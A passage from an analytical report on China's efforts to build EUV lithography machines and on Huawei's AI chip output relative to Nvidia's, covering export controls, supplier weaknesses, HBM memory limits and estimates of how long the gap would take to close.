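| Chinese EUV machines | Before 2030 | A prototype, with no working chip reported |

The same roadmap set a target of 30% Chinese equipment for making 20–14 nm chips before 2025. That target may still be unmet. Shivakumar and colleagues say China has exceeded it, citing Chinese toolmakers' 35% share of the home market, but that share is an average over every kind of fab.

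State support probably helps most by guaranteeing demand. ASML's suppliers had to decide whether EUV would be profitable, and in its early years chipmakers bought only tens of machines a year. AI Futures Project thinks Chinese chipmakers could want more than 100 EUV machines a year. A Chinese supplier of mirrors or lasers can therefore invest with much less fear of having no buyers.

### Weak suppliers, reluctant fabs and scattered projects

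Some of the plainest criticism of China's chip industry comes from the people who run it. In *Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), SMIC's co-founder and other executives complained that companies duplicated one another's work, that statistics were unreliable and that the "national effort" had produced too little practical action. They also recommended building up leading companies, which would suit those who run Naura and Empyrean, but they had little reason to invent faults in their own suppliers and customers.

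Pan and Chen reported for Reuters that the executives wanted one organisation to allocate money and people so that separate breakthroughs could become a complete EUV machine. The suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf were already leaders in their fields before working on EUV. Many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university and state research and have little experience making the same precise part repeatedly.

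An EUV production line needs other specialized tools besides the lithography machine. Triolo points to mask writers, which use electron beams to draw the patterns on masks. The main suppliers are IMS Nanofabrication and Japan's NuFlare, and no Chinese company is known to have an equivalent for leading-edge EUV masks. Hangzhou's government has announced an electron-beam machine called Xizhi, which can draw lines 8 nm wide. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes it as useful for research and possibly masks, but far too slow to print chips in volume.

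One late component can delay the whole production line. If an EUV line needs ten difficult components, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready by a certain year, the chance that all ten are ready by then is about 11%.

TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep EUV development going, and a TSMC director described TSMC's and ASML's engineers as "one team". SMIC, with revenue of about $8 billion in 2024, is a much smaller partner than TSMC, which had revenue of $122 billion in 2025. SMIC's engineers may also find it harder than TSMC's to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a flaw.

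Testing a bad machine is expensive. If the machine cut the yield of a 400 mm² die from 35% to 30%, the fab would lose one in seven of its working dies. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC and CXMT have both suffered significant yield losses from Chinese equipment but are continuing their trials. Another chipmaker had kept an SMEE lithography machine for a year without getting it to work properly. The AI boom raises the cost of testing, because a full fab has to use capacity that could have made chips to sell.

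According to heise's *Lithography systems*, the executives proposed incentives for testing new products and tolerating failures along the supply chain. They also wanted a public production line with China's most advanced processes, where companies could test machines, materials and software. This would spare commercial fabs some of the losses, but a shared line would produce far less data than several busy fabs.

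**Scattered projects.** China has more than 180 companies working on wafer-fabrication equipment, according to executives cited by TrendForce. Triolo describes two rival camps, one of about 2,000 companies led by Huawei and the other made up of SMIC and the established toolmakers. They compete for engineers, government money and influence. Local governments add to the confusion because good news about a project helps them win recognition and funding from Beijing.

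Some duplication between teams is useful because one failed design doesn't stop the whole programme. But lithography needs so many specialists that splitting them among several teams could leave each team too small. The government seems to have begun combining teams, since Aishengna reportedly absorbed some from SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers could help Chinese customers plan, install and troubleshoot advanced production lines. Industry sources told Allen that some also researched advanced processes for these customers. Chinese toolmakers could also buy American components and advice. The rules introduced that month cut off much of this help.

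China depends less on foreign science than it once did. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links Chinese patents to the research behind them and finds that China's share of that research rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, passing the American share in 2021. These figures cover patents in every field, and much of what chip engineers know never appears in scientific papers, so they are weak evidence about the loss of practical help.

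### Do export controls slow China down or speed it up?

Triolo argues that the controls were "rocket fuel" for Chinese toolmakers because the controls gave them customers. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues more broadly that the controls have helped China become self-sufficient, and sees Huawei as the main beneficiary. Shivakumar and colleagues also think the controls achieved what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. A former Naura employee quoted in The Decoder's *China's semiconductor independence push* says that SMIC and other fabs hardly gave Chinese suppliers a chance until the restrictions left the fabs no choice.

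Allen disagrees that the controls explain China's progress. China's government had called for self-sufficiency in chips in 2006 and set detailed targets in 2015. Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, before the main controls. China also came to dominate the equipment for making solar cells, which the United States never restricted. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, which names Triolo as an opponent, says the controls forced Chinese companies to use worse products at a critical time. It estimates that SMIC's 5 nm-class process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, also emphasizes that weaker chips force Chinese companies to use more chips and more power.

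Allen agrees with the other side that the fear of controls changed behaviour. In 2019, before any significant controls applied to YMTC, the company and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work on replacing American technology. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the extra demand for Chinese tools outweighs the loss of foreign tools, parts and advice.

Chinese toolmakers' growth gives each side some support. Nikkei Asia found that the combined revenue of China's top five had grown by 473% since 2019, or about 42% a year if the period ends in 2024. But Allen found that research spending by eight listed toolmakers grew very quickly before the controls and somewhat more slowly after 2021. Market share is better evidence, because sales also rise when the whole market grows. Yole Group estimates that the Chinese-made share nearly tripled between 2021 and 2025, after years of state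 support had achieved little. The controls probably caused much of that increase.

Lithography has not had the same boom, although it has had state support for longer than the controls have existed. Triolo's side could reply that Chinese lithography firms never had guaranteed customers, because fabs could still buy from ASML. China bought €8.92 billion of ASML's machines in 2024, 41% of the company's system sales. This argument holds for DUV machines but not for EUV machines, which no Chinese chipmaker has ever been able to import. The complete denial of EUV led to a large national programme, but that programme has not produced a commercial machine. Allen cites a 2024 Bernstein analysis in which a technology's complexity predicted China's progress better than the strictness of the controls did.

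In November 2026, SMEE said that several of its simpler, dry lithography machines had processed more than 10 million wafers at leading Chinese fabs, according to Ma. If each machine exposed 150 wafers an hour and ran 60% of the time, four machines could process that many in a little over three years. If true, the claim would be real progress for SMEE, but it doesn't imply large sales.

Comparing chipmakers that lost foreign tools at different times could provide better evidence. YMTC lost access to American equipment in 2022, and CXMT in January 2025. If the controls speed up substitution, YMTC should have adopted Chinese tools sooner than CXMT did. Its yields and output would show how much the switch hurt production. The MATCH Act would provide another test by ending China's imports of immersion machines. The result would support Triolo if Aishengna's machines then improved much faster than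 before, and Allen if Chinese fabs simply expanded more slowly.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications before and after American restrictions, in affected and unaffected fields. American applications in the affected fields fell by 12–90% relative to those from other foreign regions. This suggests that less American technology reached China, but patent counts can't show whether Chinese engineers replaced it.

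The controls have probably sped up the adoption of tools that Chinese companies could already nearly make. They have done much less to speed up lithography, and they have made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China.

### Could advanced AI shorten the work?

AI Futures Project considers AI a large source of uncertainty in its lithography forecast. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and coding agents can already help write such code. But engineers also have to make and test physical parts, and better software can't get a wafer through a fab much faster.

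| Work | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine controls | Writing and checking code | Trials on the machine |
| Mirrors | Simulating coatings and planning corrections | Polishing, coating and measuring |
| Light source | Simulating the plasma | Long tests of power and wear |
| Chip production | Finding the causes of defects | Running new wafers |
| Chip design | Writing code and test cases | Making and testing the first chips |

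Suppose a process change takes 13 weeks to run through the fab and engineers then need three weeks to analyse the results. They can complete about 3.3 rounds a year. If AI cuts the analysis to two days, they can complete about 3.9, only 20% more. AI would help more if it chose better experiments, so that engineers needed fewer rounds.

Mirrors and light sources have similar limits. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optics for ASML's newest EUV machines took more than 10 million working hours to develop, or about 5,600 years of work for one person. AI could do some of the calculations, but each set of optics still takes a year to make. Testing directly whether a light-source part lasts 30,000 hours would take nearly three and a half years of continuous running, though engineers can shorten some tests by wearing parts out faster.

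A simple formula shows how these limits affect the total:

new time = old time × (physical share + software share / speed-up)

AI Futures Project's product-level method gives 2037 as its earliest date for large-scale use of Chinese EUV machines, 11 years after 2026. The shares and speed-ups below are invented. The last column assumes that better simulations also remove a quarter of the physical work.

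| Share of time spent on software tasks | Software tasks 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 10 times faster, with a quarter less physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.5 years | 9.0 years | 6.8 years |
| 40% | 8.1 years | 7.0 years | 5.4 years |

Making software work ten times faster instead of three times saves a year at most, while removing a quarter of the physical work saves about two years. AI Futures Project suggests that automated laboratories could run experiments faster and that AI researchers could learn more from each one. Those advances would matter more for lithography than faster coding would. Triolo agrees that AI could shorten parts of the EUV effort, but thinks nothing can replace experience on a demanding production line.

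AI could shorten chip design more easily, since engineers spend about two-thirds of design time checking that circuits work. *Key Technological Challenges and Collaborative Innovation Pathways of China's Integrated Circuits* proposes AI-assisted design software as one way around foreign restrictions. But faster design would add few chips while Chinese designers are waiting for space on SMIC's production lines and for memory.

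### Who would have the stronger AI?

American companies have much more computing power than Chinese ones, so they can train larger models and run more AI agents. Chinese developers have partly made up for this with efficient methods. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier American rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Asia Society says that R1 rivalled leading American models but that Chinese companies struggle to serve all their users. Zhipu AI, for example, had to cut new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their previous daily level.

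That shortage need not hold back a national lithography programme. Even 10,000 H100-equivalents would be only 0.4% of ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power available to China, and the government could prioritise the programme. The quality of the models and data would probably matter more. ASML can train AI on records from its machines in commercial fabs, while China has no EUV production data of its own.

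ASML, TSMC and Nvidia can also use AI to improve their products. If AI speeds up everyone's work equally, China will get its own EUV machines sooner, but its competitors will have better ones by then. China would narrow the gap only if AI helped more with reproducing a known machine than with inventing the next one. This is plausible, because Chinese engineers can check their results against a design that works. However, stronger models and better production data could give ASML a larger advantage.

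## How large is the gap in AI chip output, and when could it close?

An estimate Epoch AI published in September puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Part of that output depends on a dwindling stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. If that share kept doubling every two years, Huawei would match Nvidia around 2041.

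### What the two companies make in 2026

Epoch AI estimated how many chips Huawei could finish with each kind of memory it can get, then added up the results. The median estimate is 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. The last two columns below follow from that total and the Ascend 950's performance, which is about half an H100's.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents each | Total |
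|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign HBM provide 43% of the computing power. The older 910C also does more arithmetic than the 950, which has much smaller processor dies. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that this drop in performance may be a sign that SMIC and other Chinese fabs are struggling to make powerful AI chips in quantity.

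Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei will make, and each is on average six to seven times as powerful, so Nvidia's output in total computing power is roughly 25 times Huawei's. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, its output reaches 6% of Nvidia's.

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of the year, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). To reach 1.5 million for the year, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 60% more than in the first. This is possible, since IDC's figure for early 2025 and Epoch AI's total for that year imply a similar jump in the second half of 2025.

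The 950DT is the least certain part of the estimate, because large-scale deliveries may not begin until early 2027. Without any 950DTs, Huawei would make 1.18 million chips, close to twice what it shipped in the first half. Its computing output would fall from 3.8% to 3.1% of Nvidia's, so a delay would matter little to the comparison.

Weak demand doesn't explain the low numbers. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for Chinese customers.

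### Output with Chinese HBM alone

Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make once its foreign HBM is gone. It started from the forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. It then assumed how much of the memory each company would get:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
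| Nvidia's share of the world's HBM | 52% | 44% | 44% |

Huawei's share falls because other Chinese chip designers are expanding and will want more of the same memory.

On these assumptions, Huawei's output grows from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under a million in 2028, while Nvidia's grows from 23 million to nearly 100 million. The gap shrinks from almost 200-fold to about 100-fold. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges are wide, but the gap stays above 20-fold even at their extremes.

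This calculation leaves out the 950PR, which needs no HBM and of which Huawei plans 750,000 for 2026. Adding these to the 950DTs with Chinese HBM gives 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. If the 950PR's memory is Chinese, this is a better estimate of what China can make without foreign memory. But the 950PR's slower memory makes it much less useful than the 950DT for generating long answers.

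### From a shortage of memory to a shortage of performance

Epoch AI splits the gap into two parts. The first is how much usable HBM each company has, after losses in making the memory and packaging the chips. The second is how much computing power each company gets from a gigabyte of it. Multiplying the two gives the gap in output:

output gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

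In 2026 this is 73 × 2.7, or about 197. In 2028 it is 11 × 9, or about 99. The next table gives rough amounts behind these ratios. It uses the memory and performance of the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make, which are the 96 GB version of the 950DT in 2026 and the 288 GB Ascend 960 in 2028.

| | 2026 | 2028 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's usable HBM | 23 million GB | 280 million GB | 12-fold |
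| Nvidia's usable HBM | 1.7 billion GB | 3.1 billion GB | 1.8-fold |
| Huawei's H100-equivalents per 1,000 GB | 5.3 | 3.5 | Down by a third |
| Nvidia's H100-equivalents per 1,000 GB | 14 | 32 | 2.2-fold |

In 2026, the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for most of the gap. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia and used it in the same chips as now, it would be only 2.7 times behind. In 2028, having as much HBM as Nvidia would still leave Huawei nine times behind. HBM would still limit the number of chips Huawei could make, but those chips would provide much less computing power per gigabyte than Nvidia's.

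Much of the change comes from Nvidia's faster chips. The B300, one of its main chips of 2026, does about seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach 17.5-fold in 2027. Huawei's own choices also contribute. The 960 has twice the computing power of the 950DT but three times the memory of the 950DT's smaller version, so it has less computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

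Epoch AI estimated how much AI computing power Huawei could produce in 2028 if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide that year. Huawei would make about 11 million H100-equivalents, only 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers this scenario implausible, and the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price of $15 per gigabyte.

### A smaller gap in memory bandwidth

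Memory bandwidth limits how quickly chips can generate answers, so Epoch AI also compared the total bandwidth of the chips each company makes, again with only Chinese HBM.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output, in units of one H100's memory bandwidth | 0.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Huawei as a share of Nvidia | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Gap in memory bandwidth | 71-fold | 32-fold |
| Gap in arithmetic | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

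Huawei is several years behind, but its gap is smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic because memory has improved more slowly from one generation of chips to the next. Nvidia's B300 reads memory twice as fast as Huawei's 950DT. If the 950DT sells for $20,000 and the B300 for $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

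Huawei is therefore closer to Nvidia in running models for users than in training large models, because training takes far more arithmetic. By 2028, Nvidia will also have pulled ahead in bandwidth per gigabyte, with 2.9 times as much as Huawei.

### An optimistic case for 2030

Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030, and some estimates put China's total DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of that year. Epoch AI considered a scenario with 2 million wafers a month, 30% of them for HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026.

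Huawei could then make roughly 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The estimate is rough because Epoch AI had to guess the specifications of the Ascend 980, the only chip it assumes Huawei would make that year. It assumed the 980 would have four times the computing power of the 960 but only a third more memory. The resulting increase in computing power per gigabyte of memory accounts for a factor of three in the 12- to 18-fold growth in output between 2028 and 2030.

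Even this output would be only 12–18% of Nvidia's in 2028. If Nvidia's output kept growing 2.1-fold a year, as Epoch AI forecasts for 2026 to 2028, Huawei would make about 3–4% as much as Nvidia in 2030. That is the same share as in 2026, but without the foreign memory.

The optimistic case would also need many more processor wafers. With the earlier figures of 49 working dies per wafer and an 80% packaging yield, each wafer produces about 20 finished Ascend 950s, equivalent to ten H100s. SMIC's N+4 process might raise that to 12 H100s.

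| | Output from the Ascend 950 and later chips | Processor wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 540,000 H100-equivalents | 4,500 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM alone | Nearly 1 million | 8,000 |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 million | 83,000–125,000 |

Until 2028 SMIC can easily supply enough processor dies. In the 2030 case, Huawei alone would need about as many advanced wafers as all of China hopes to make by 2027 or 2028, and at least four times as many as the country made in early 2026. Doubling the yield would halve the number of wafers needed. SMIC's output could still replace HBM as the limit on AI chip production, leaving some of the additional memory without processors.

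### How long the gap would take to close

Suppose Nvidia's output is G times China's, and China's grows r times as fast. If China's output triples each year while Nvidia's doubles, for example, r is 1.5. After t years the gap is G / rᵗ, and it closes when this equals 1:

years to close = ln(gap) / ln(relative yearly growth)

| Gap today | r = 1.25 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
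| 25-fold | 14.4 years | 7.9 years | 4.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 100-fold | 20.6 years | 11.4 years | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 200-fold | 23.7 years | 13.1 years | 7.6 years | 4.8 years |

The time needed to close the gap depends more on relative growth, r, than on the gap's size. A 200-fold gap is eight times as large as a 25-fold gap but takes only about 65% longer to close at the same r. Cutting r from 2 to 1.25 triples the time.

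China would find it very hard to grow its output twice as fast as Nvidia. Nvidia's output grows 2.1-fold a year, so China's would have to grow 4.2-fold a year for 4.6 years to close the gap. China would by then be making around 700 million H100-equivalents a year, 30 times what Nvidia makes in 2026. The power plants and data centres for that many chips would also take years to build, so growth would probably slow before output reached that level.

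On Epoch AI's path, the gap falls from 200-fold to 100-fold in two years, so r is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. The table extends this path and some others beyond the years Epoch AI modelled. The results illustrate how the formula works and are not forecasts.

| Assumption | Gap at the start | r | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI's pace continues | 100-fold in 2028 | 1.41 | 2041 |
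| The same, measured in memory bandwidth | 32-fold in 2028 | 1.49 | 2036–2037 |
| Optimistic 2030 case, Nvidia still growing 2.1-fold a year | 29-fold in 2030 | 1.85 | 2035–2036 |
| Optimistic 2030 case, Nvidia's output frozen from 2028 | 7-fold in 2030 | 3.9 | 2031–2032 |

The third row assumes that Huawei's output almost quadruples every year until the mid-2030s. The last row assumes the same growth for Huawei and none for Nvidia. Nvidia would stop growing only if demand for AI chips collapsed or something stopped production at TSMC or the Korean memory makers. A collapse in demand could also leave Huawei with less money to expand.

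The gap can also be expressed as a lag in years. If Nvidia's output grows 2.1-fold a year, a company that makes a 25th as much now makes what Nvidia made 4.3 years ago. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) similarly expect Huawei to remain around four years behind in both chip performance and total output until 2030. Even if Huawei grows very quickly, it will shorten the lag only if it grows faster than Nvidia.

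### What could change the estimates

Comparing Nvidia with Huawei leaves out the rest of each country's industry. According to IDC, four other Chinese designers, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon, together shipped about two-thirds as many chips in China as Huawei did in the first half of 2026. If their chips are as powerful as Huawei's on average, the five companies will make about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

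But Nvidia gets only 52% of the world's HBM, and most of the rest goes to other non-Chinese designers, such as Google and AMD. If these companies get as much computing power from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, the total outside China is about 44 million H100-equivalents. That would make China's share 3.4%, close to the figure for Huawei and Nvidia alone.

Nvidia depends on TSMC's fabs and Korean memory, so the comparison is not strictly between China and the United States. The United States would have a much smaller lead if it had to make everything at home.

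Nobody outside CXMT knows how it will divide its HBM among customers. The 100-fold gap for 2028 is based on Huawei getting 65% of it. The gap would be 68-fold if Huawei got all of it and 150-fold if Huawei got 40%. Epoch AI may have overestimated Huawei's share for 2026, since Cambricon and T-Head were among the first to test CXMT's HBM3E.

The estimate for smuggled memory is even weaker. Epoch AI looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, counted the excess as sales of smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte, and assumed that 80% of that memory went to Huawei. It calls the result highly speculative.

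**Nvidia's plans are uncertain too.** Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main chip in 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 GB of memory. Early reports put the figure at 1,000 GB, but more recent ones put it as low as 192 GB because HBM is scarce. The less memory each chip needs, the more chips Nvidia can make from the same supply. If every Nvidia chip in 2028 had 1,000 GB and twice the performance of an ordinary Rubin, the highest that Epoch AI considers likely, the gap would be around 50-fold instead of 100-fold.

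Huawei could save memory in the same way. Cutting the 960's memory from 288 GB to 144 GB would let Huawei make twice as many chips and would also halve the gap, if SMIC supplied twice as many dies. But models that need a lot of memory would then have to run across more chips, which would spend more time exchanging data.

**Huawei has brought forward the launch of its Ascend 960 chips.** In September 2025 it announced three new series of Ascend chips for the following three years, with the 960 due at the end of 2027. A year later it moved the 960DT to the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR to the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). It also doubled the 960PR's planned performance in FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits, according to Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026).

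The new schedule came out after Epoch AI built its model, but it changes the output estimates less than might be expected. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit arithmetic, so faster FP4 alone doesn't raise its estimates. Faster FP4 would still add computing power for models that work well in that format, as more now do. Releasing the 960DT earlier wouldn't raise total output either while HBM is the limit, because it provides less arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM than the 96 GB 950DT. Somala and Bye took the new plans into account and still expected a lag of about four years.

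**The gap may be wider than chip specifications suggest.** McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found Huawei's 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, whereas its specifications suggest about 80%. If all of Huawei's chips fell short by the same proportion, its 880,000 H100-equivalents would be worth about 670,000, or 2.9% of Nvidia's output.

Software probably explains much of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei says its AI chips have 5,270 monthly active developers, which is a small number to find and fix such problems.

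Better software could also increase the computing power Huawei's chips deliver, without more chips. SemiAnalysis measured a nearly fivefold difference in speed between two programs for running models on identical Nvidia hardware. Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, so they have a strong incentive to help Huawei improve its software, though Nvidia's customers also help Nvidia improve its software.

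### How other estimates compare

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 range from 250,000 chips to more than 5 million, mainly because they make different assumptions about memory.

| Source and date | Chips in 2026 | Memory assumed |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | Chinese HBM only |
| McGuire, December 2025, median case | 1 million | Not estimated separately |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 1.5 million | All sources, including non-HBM |
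| McGuire, December 2025, high case | 2 million | Not estimated separately |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Over 5 million | Unlimited |

SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 of the 910C, which needs eight stacks. Epoch AI expects CXMT and XMC together to supply only about half that many stacks. Its estimate of chips with Chinese HBM is still similar, at 240,000, because these are 950DTs, which need only four stacks each.

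The biggest difference between the two is the 950PR. SemiAnalysis thought slower kinds of memory were unsuitable for leading models and doubted that Huawei could make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Huawei used slower memory in the 950PR anyway and designed the chip for a narrower range of tasks.

SemiAnalysis's figure of 5 million 910Cs indicates how much the memory shortage limits Huawei's output. That many chips would provide about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output. But at a 30% yield, Huawei would need nearly 35,000 wafers a month for the dies, and Nikkei Asia's sources put the upper limit for the whole country at 20,000. Even with unlimited HBM, Huawei would probably have made far fewer than 5 million.

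McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who argues for keeping export controls, deliberately used high estimates of Huawei's production to test that argument. In the high case, Huawei produces 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, the figure falls to 1% by 2027. McGuire expected Huawei to fall further behind because it would still be making the 950 chip in 2027 while Nvidia moved to much faster chips. Huawei's new schedule weakens that assumption, but only if Huawei can get enough memory for the 960.

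Epoch AI's total also matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. The match is only limited support for the total, because half of that total comes from Huawei's reported plan for the 950PR.

More optimistic accounts of China's progress usually measure something other than total output. Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, a report by a technology research firm, puts China one generation behind in HBM, with CXMT shipping an HBM3E equivalent in 2026 and planning HBM4 for 2027. It also expects falling memory prices in 2028 to give China a chance to catch up. But the generation gap is a poor measure of quantity, and Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026. At the end of October, CXMT was still only preparing for limited HBM3E production.

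Forecasts of China's home market can be even more misleading, because a company's market share can rise when a competitor leaves. The Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect Chinese companies to replace almost all foreign AI chips in China. If Nvidia had sold nothing there in the first half of 2026, Huawei's share would have been 42% instead of 28%, without Huawei selling any more chips.

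Estimates of how many Ascend 950s match one Nvidia Blackwell also vary. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates 4.5 to 5.1, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said four, and Epoch AI estimates nearly seven. Epoch AI's figure is likely higher because it compares the chips in FP4, a 4-bit format in which the B300 is especially fast, while Tech Buzz China probably used 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's output totals already use 8-bit numbers, so the lower ratio wouldn't change them much.

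Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents, rather than chip counts, to estimate the capacity of Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has room for up to 286 megawatts of AI computing equipment, with about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Comparing two sites can't confirm a national estimate, since Huawei could be spreading its chips over many smaller sites. But Horinger is among China's largest, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.
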